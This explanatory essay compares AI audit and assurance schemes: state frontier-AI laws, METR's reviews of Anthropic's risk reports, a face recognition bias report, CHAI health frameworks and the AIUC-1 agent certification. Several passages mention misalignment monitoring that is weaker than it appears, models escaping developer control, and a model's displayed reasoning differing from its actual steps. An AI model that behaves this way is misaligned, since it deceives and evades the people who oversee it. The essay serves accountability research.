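Credo AI's policy staff came closer to proposing mandatory audits in 2023, in slides for Connecticut that let companies choose between publishing an impact assessment and submitting it to an audit. A company could therefore publish an inaccurate assessment without an audit, or have its assessment audited and never make it public.

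NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department agency, went much further and recommended that federal agencies require independent audits and inspections of high-risk AI systems, in some cases both before release and continuously afterwards. It also called for certification of auditors, standard disclosures, and registers of high-risk systems, incidents and audits. The agency's head, Alan Davidson, told reporters that "high risk" would look different in each sector, according to Axios (2024). NTIA therefore shared Singh's view that risk depends on context, but it still recommended compulsory audits.

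Disclosure is not enough on its own. According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), its effect depends on liability law, regulation, and customers' ability to use the information when they buy. Singh stressed the last of these in her 2023 statement, since buyers could use disclosures to compare vendors. A hospital could choose a scanning system this way, but its patients usually could not.

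The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) opposed compulsory audits as well as early regulation. It told NTIA that it had "strong apprehensions" about such audits because the field still needed more research, standardisation and practitioners. New York's inconsistent audits lend this some support. NTIA's plan to write audit guidelines and certify auditors partly addressed these concerns, though it would have taken time.

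### Three state laws for the largest developers

Since then, three states have passed disclosure laws for developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois gives the largest developers until 2028 to meet some requirements. All three laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws are similar enough to set a national standard in practice, because the developers operate in all three states.

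Illinois has passed a law requiring the independent audits that Singh's statements to Congress left out. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require such audits of frontier AI. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

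The auditors will check whether a company follows its own published framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A developer that promises outside tests of every model fails if it skips one, while a developer that promises only to consider outside tests can pass without running any. Singh had objected in New York to auditors who write their own rules, and in Illinois the audited company writes many of the rules. Companies' own frameworks are also hard to compare, so the reports may not produce the benchmarks she hoped for.

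These laws are also narrower than what Singh asked for. The Illinois frameworks cover catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control and causes mass casualties, so a rejected loan applicant would learn nothing from them.

### What outsiders learned from unpublished material

Some frontier developers already agree to outside scrutiny. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined the company's claim that misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend.

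The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could not have learned this.

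Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's report. They could notice examples Anthropic had kept out of the public version, but not problems it had never written down. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The reviewers say they made minor changes after its comments but altered none of their conclusions.

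METR has had more material for its reviews of a different risk, that AI will automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) published a review that drew on other unpublished documents. The original version of that review concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive other data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact confidential information from the November review, but METR had the right to tell readers about any redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing information.

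## What counts as evidence in face recognition, health care and AI agents

Singh told the Senate in 2023 that every AI system should have a report card. Credo AI has helped produce something close to one for a company that sells face recognition software. The OECD's *Credo AI Transparency Reports*, a case study dated June 2024, does not name the company but says it commissioned the report because customers wanted to know how accurate and fair its identity checks were.

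### False matches and false non-matches

An identity check compares two photos, such as a new customer's selfie and the picture in a passport. The software gives the pair a similarity score and accepts it if the score reaches a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the software accepts, and each such error lets an impostor in. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it rejects, and each of these errors keeps a real customer out.

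Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs showing the same person and 10,000 pairs showing different people.

| Threshold | Same-person pairs rejected | False non-match rate | Different-person pairs accepted | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10 | 1% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 30 | 3% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 80 | 8% | 1 | 0.01% |

A vendor that publishes only one of the two rates can make that rate look as good as it likes by moving the threshold. The provider used Credo AI's platform to measure both rates at several thresholds, following the guidelines of NIST's face recognition tests, so customers can see the trade-off. A bank worried about fraud might choose 0.90 and accept wrongly rejecting 80 of every 1,000 customers, but a gym probably would not.

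The report also gave results for combined demographic groups, such as older women with darker skin. Separate figures for sex and skin colour can hide a high error rate in one combined group. When analysts tested the search tool of the UK's police national database at one of its lower settings, it produced false positives for 5.5% of black subjects. The rate was 0.4% for black men and 9.9% for black women, according to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI. The police tool searches a whole database for a face, so its rates are not comparable with those of an identity check, but a similar gap could appear in either.

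### What 100 million comparisons are worth

Credo AI helped the provider put together a set of photos of real people, with a range of ages, genders, apparent skin types and lighting. The provider had never used these photos, which is a strength because software often does better on photos that its developers have already used to train or adjust it. But the provider helped assemble the set, and unfamiliar photos can still be easy ones. "Apparent" skin type is also a judgement, and the OECD notes in another Credo AI case study that such labels are subject to observer bias.

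The provider ran more than 100 million comparisons, which the case study presents as a way to make the results statistically significant. That number overstates the size of the sample. If a tester compares every image with every other, *n* images produce *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so about 14,150 images are enough for 100 million pairs.

Each of the 14,150 images also appears in 14,149 pairs, so one badly lit photo can affect thousands of comparisons. Treating the pairs as 100 million separate pieces of evidence will make the results look far more certain than they are.

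The problem is worse for false non-matches. Suppose the images show 2,830 people, with five photos of each. Five photos make ten pairs, so only 28,300 of the 100 million comparisons are between photos of the same person and can show how often the software rejects the right person. If the tester splits the people into 20 combined groups of equal size, each group has about 140 people and 1,400 same-person pairs. A false non-match rate of 1% would mean 14 errors in a group, and three or four people with one odd photo each could account for nearly all of them.

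The dataset may well have been larger than this. But a customer would learn more from the number of people in each group than from the number of comparisons.

The case study acknowledges two other limits. The test did not account for how faces change with age, although a passport photo can be ten years old. The images also varied too little in quality to represent real conditions. Both limits probably made the software look better than it would in daily use.

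The provider commissioned the report for its customers. The public case study describes the method but omits the error rates, so an outsider cannot tell whether the software performed well. The UK government also lists the case study, but according to DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, inclusion is not an endorsement of the technique or the organisation.

A British test separated the roles more clearly. NPL, the UK's national measurement laboratory, evaluated an algorithm from the vendor Idemia that the Home Office plans to use. The laboratory followed two international testing standards and used faces from the Metropolitan Police's dataset. The Home Office commissioned the work and has an interest in a good result, but the laboratory neither makes nor uses the software, and anyone can read its report.

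Any such report describes one version of the software. The vendor Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, its worst group, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 update to 0.5% in the version it submitted in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Customers do not always install the new version. Police in New South Wales had been using a Cognitec algorithm that they licensed in 2011 and never updated, so they would have learned very little about it from a report on the 2024 version.

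### Outside rules and private thresholds in health care

In the face recognition case, the provider and Credo AI took their measures from NIST. In health care, Credo AI joined the partner programme of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in April 2026. Clinicians founded CHAI, which now has more than 3,000 members, including health systems, patient groups, universities and technology companies. In an interview for CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026), Singh said that CHAI develops frameworks for evaluating health AI and Credo AI "operationalizes" them.

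A hospital with a chatbot for patients, for example, can use a Policy Pack that turns CHAI's framework into controls. Credo AI also maps the controls to other rules, including the health privacy law HIPAA and guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The hospital can then use one test result as evidence for several sets of requirements.

Singh advises organisations to list every AI system they use, then take at least one high-risk use through the whole process. They learn what to measure, where to find the evidence and how to validate it, and end up with what she calls "audit-ready evidence". An auditor still has to check that evidence, and Credo AI's announcement does not require hospitals to hire one.

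CHAI's partners attest that they follow its recommended governance controls and then review this with CHAI. CHAI does not certify Credo AI, and the announcement recommends that anyone who uses a partner's product verify the controls before deployment.

Singh also said in the interview that Credo AI makes risk "configurable", which means that customers decide how much is acceptable. Her example was a patient-facing chatbot, whose limits for fairness and toxicity can vary between organisations. This approach is in some tension with her earlier views.

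Suppose two hospitals buy the same chatbot, and a test finds eight offensive replies in 1,000. The chatbot passes at the first hospital, which allows ten, and fails at the second, which allows five, even though it would offend patients equally at both.

In 2022 Singh told New York that someone independent of both the vendor and the employer should write the rules of an audit. A hospital that sets its own limit is in the same position as an employer that writes its own audit rules. The two views are compatible if the hospital's limit and the auditor's limit serve different purposes. A hospital has to decide how much risk it will take, as a bank decides how many bad loans it can absorb. An auditor who reports to the public should apply a limit that the hospital did not choose. If the public limit were seven offensive replies in 1,000, the first hospital would fail whatever its own tolerance,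 and the second could keep its stricter limit.

Singh seems to hold a similar view, since she said in the same interview that no organisation in health care can define "good" alone. Credo AI has also worked this way before. According to the OECD, an earlier client, a reinsurer, assessed its models against both internal policies and regulatory requirements.

Often there is no public limit. Singh described health care's rules as fragmented, and New York's hiring law sets no pass mark. Without a public limit, the hospital's private threshold is the only pass mark, and a patient learns almost nothing from "within our risk tolerance" unless the hospital also publishes that threshold. A hospital could also raise its limit from five to ten after seeing the result. Credo AI's log of decisions would help catch this only if an auditor checked the log.

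### Who does what under AIUC-1

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, involves much more outside checking. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. In September 2026 Credo AI announced, under the company's name rather than Singh's, that it had added the standard to its platform. It promised customers "continuous governance" and "a stronger path to independent audit".

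The standard has 51 requirements, according to ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1*, and covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and harm to society. In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response illustrates how the requirements work with the risk that an agent makes an unauthorised refund. The company shows that the agent can use only approved payment tools and has a spending limit, and that the system records every payment. A tester then tries to make the agent break these rules.

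AIUC wants overseers to rely on records of what an agent did, such as the tools it used and the approvals it received. It advises them to treat the model's account of its reasoning as unverified, because the displayed reasoning may differ from the steps the model took. For the refund agent, the payment record is better evidence than the agent's explanation of why it paid.

Certification involves five jobs, and the question of independence has a different answer for each.

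Schellman (2026), the first firm to audit against AIUC-1, reports that AIUC wrote the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE, and that more than 60 corporate security leaders belong to its consortium. This mostly meets Singh's demand for rules from outside. But ElevenLabs, which makes voice AI, holds an AIUC-1 certificate and is also a technical contributor to the standard. Standards bodies commonly let industry contribute, and this overlap would matter more if a few vendors dominated.

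According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), AIUC's staff compare a client's safeguards with the standard and then help the client fix what is missing, including policies and technical work. This is consulting, and it seems to be the stage where Credo AI's platform belongs too, since Credo AI describes the platform as a path to an audit. A consultant does not need to be independent, as long as somebody else judges the result.

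AIUC also tests the agent, putting it through thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents, and repeats the tests every quarter. This is the scheme's weakest point, because AIUC may have helped to build the safeguards it is testing. AIUC might fail even New York's independence requirement, which disqualifies anyone who helped to develop the tool.

Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it assesses controls that it helped to design. Desai was writing about a White House agreement with AI developers and did not apply this general point to AIUC, whose work the article praises. The argument is right, although Desai has an interest in it because Schellman sells independent assessments.

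A separate firm audits the controls by reviewing the policies, processes and other evidence. Schellman does this work, and so does the British standards company BSI, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. These firms come closest to being third parties, and Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant.

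The line between auditing and advising is not perfectly clear. Schellman's February announcement lists "certification guidance" among its tasks, and Sensiba describes auditors working with clients to gather evidence and identify gaps. An auditor can reasonably tell a company that it lacks a plan for handling failures, but should not write the plan.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser also points out two incentive problems. The vendor chooses its auditor, so audit firms that want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. And AIUC accredits the auditors itself, while outside accreditation bodies check the firms that certify companies under the management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

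Only AIUC can issue the certificate, after it has reviewed the material. This means AIUC writes the rules, helps companies meet them, tests the result, awards the certificate and then sells insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings.

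AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes damage. This is a good argument, and it distinguishes AIUC from rating agencies, which did not insure the bonds they rated. But it applies only to agents that AIUC insures and to losses that the policy covers. If an agent wrongly refuses 1,000 people a $20 refund and none of them sues, AIUC may lose nothing.

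AIUC declares its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board. It also warns that reliance on a few assurance providers can cause "correlated false confidence", where everyone trusts the same mistaken result. AIUC could reduce this risk in its own scheme by letting another firm run the technical tests, so that the independent auditors no longer depend on AIUC for what is probably the most informative evidence.

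A partnership with the AICPA, the American accountants' association, does part of this by combining AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's general controls, including security. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Accountants' independence rules are stricter than anything AIUC-1 seems to have of its own, but a SOC 2 examination does not cover risks specific to agents.

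### Continuous evidence and a yearly audit

Fin, a company that sells customer service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that an AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and that the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it. These tests are much more frequent than New York's yearly bias audit, but an agent can still change between them. If an agent passes a test on 1 March and its maker switches to a different model on 10 March, customers could use an untested combination of agent and model for 83 days before the next test on 1 June.

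AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that banks should reassess the affected parts of a system after any important change, for instance to the model, its instructions, its tools or its spending limits. A bank that raises its agent's refund limit from $100 to $5,000 should do this without waiting for the quarterly test.

Credo AI's answer is to collect evidence continuously. Singh told CHAI that governance is no longer a point-in-time activity. A platform that collects records every day could flag the new model on 10 March, which is an advantage over a yearly audit. But if the company running the agent fails to connect one of its payment systems, the platform will show a clean record for payments it has no data on.

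Daily records and outside tests can make up for each other's faults. An auditor could ask the agent for an unauthorised refund without warning the staff, and see whether the monitoring raises an alarm. If it does, the auditor has some reason to trust what the monitoring shows on other days.

### The three cases compared

| | Face recognition report | CHAI's framework on Credo AI's platform | AIUC-1 |
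|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the criteria | The provider and Credo AI, using NIST's measures | CHAI for the framework, each organisation for its thresholds | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Who supplied the data | The provider, with Credo AI's help | The organisation and its suppliers | The vendor for documents, AIUC for test results |
| Who checked | Credo AI and the provider, with no separate auditor named | The organisation's own staff, unless it hires an auditor | AIUC for the agent's behaviour, an accredited auditor for the controls |
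| Who can read the result | The provider's customers | The organisation and anyone it chooses to show | Anyone for the badge, buyers who obtain the report for the details |
| How soon it goes out of date | When the software changes | When the system changes or staff stop updating the file | After three months without a new test, or sooner if the agent changes |

AIUC-1 has the strongest checks of the three, despite AIUC's conflicts of interest, because an outside firm examines the controls and someone other than the vendor attacks the agent. The face recognition report has the most useful measurements, since a customer can see how often each kind of error happens to each group. CHAI's framework draws on the broadest group of people for its criteria, but it depends most on what each hospital does with those criteria.

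A certificate can also cover less than a buyer expects. AIUC-1 does not define an "AI agent", according to Zeltser, so the vendor decides which product to submit and which tools and data to include. A shop might buy a certified agent and connect it to a payment system that nobody tested. Fin advises buyers to ask for the full report as well as the badge, and to check which product and which version of the standard it covers.

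A corporate buyer can insist on seeing that report before it signs a contract. The person whose face the software rejects, the patient who talks to the chatbot and the shopper refused a refund have no contract to negotiate, and none of the three arrangements gives them a right to see the results.
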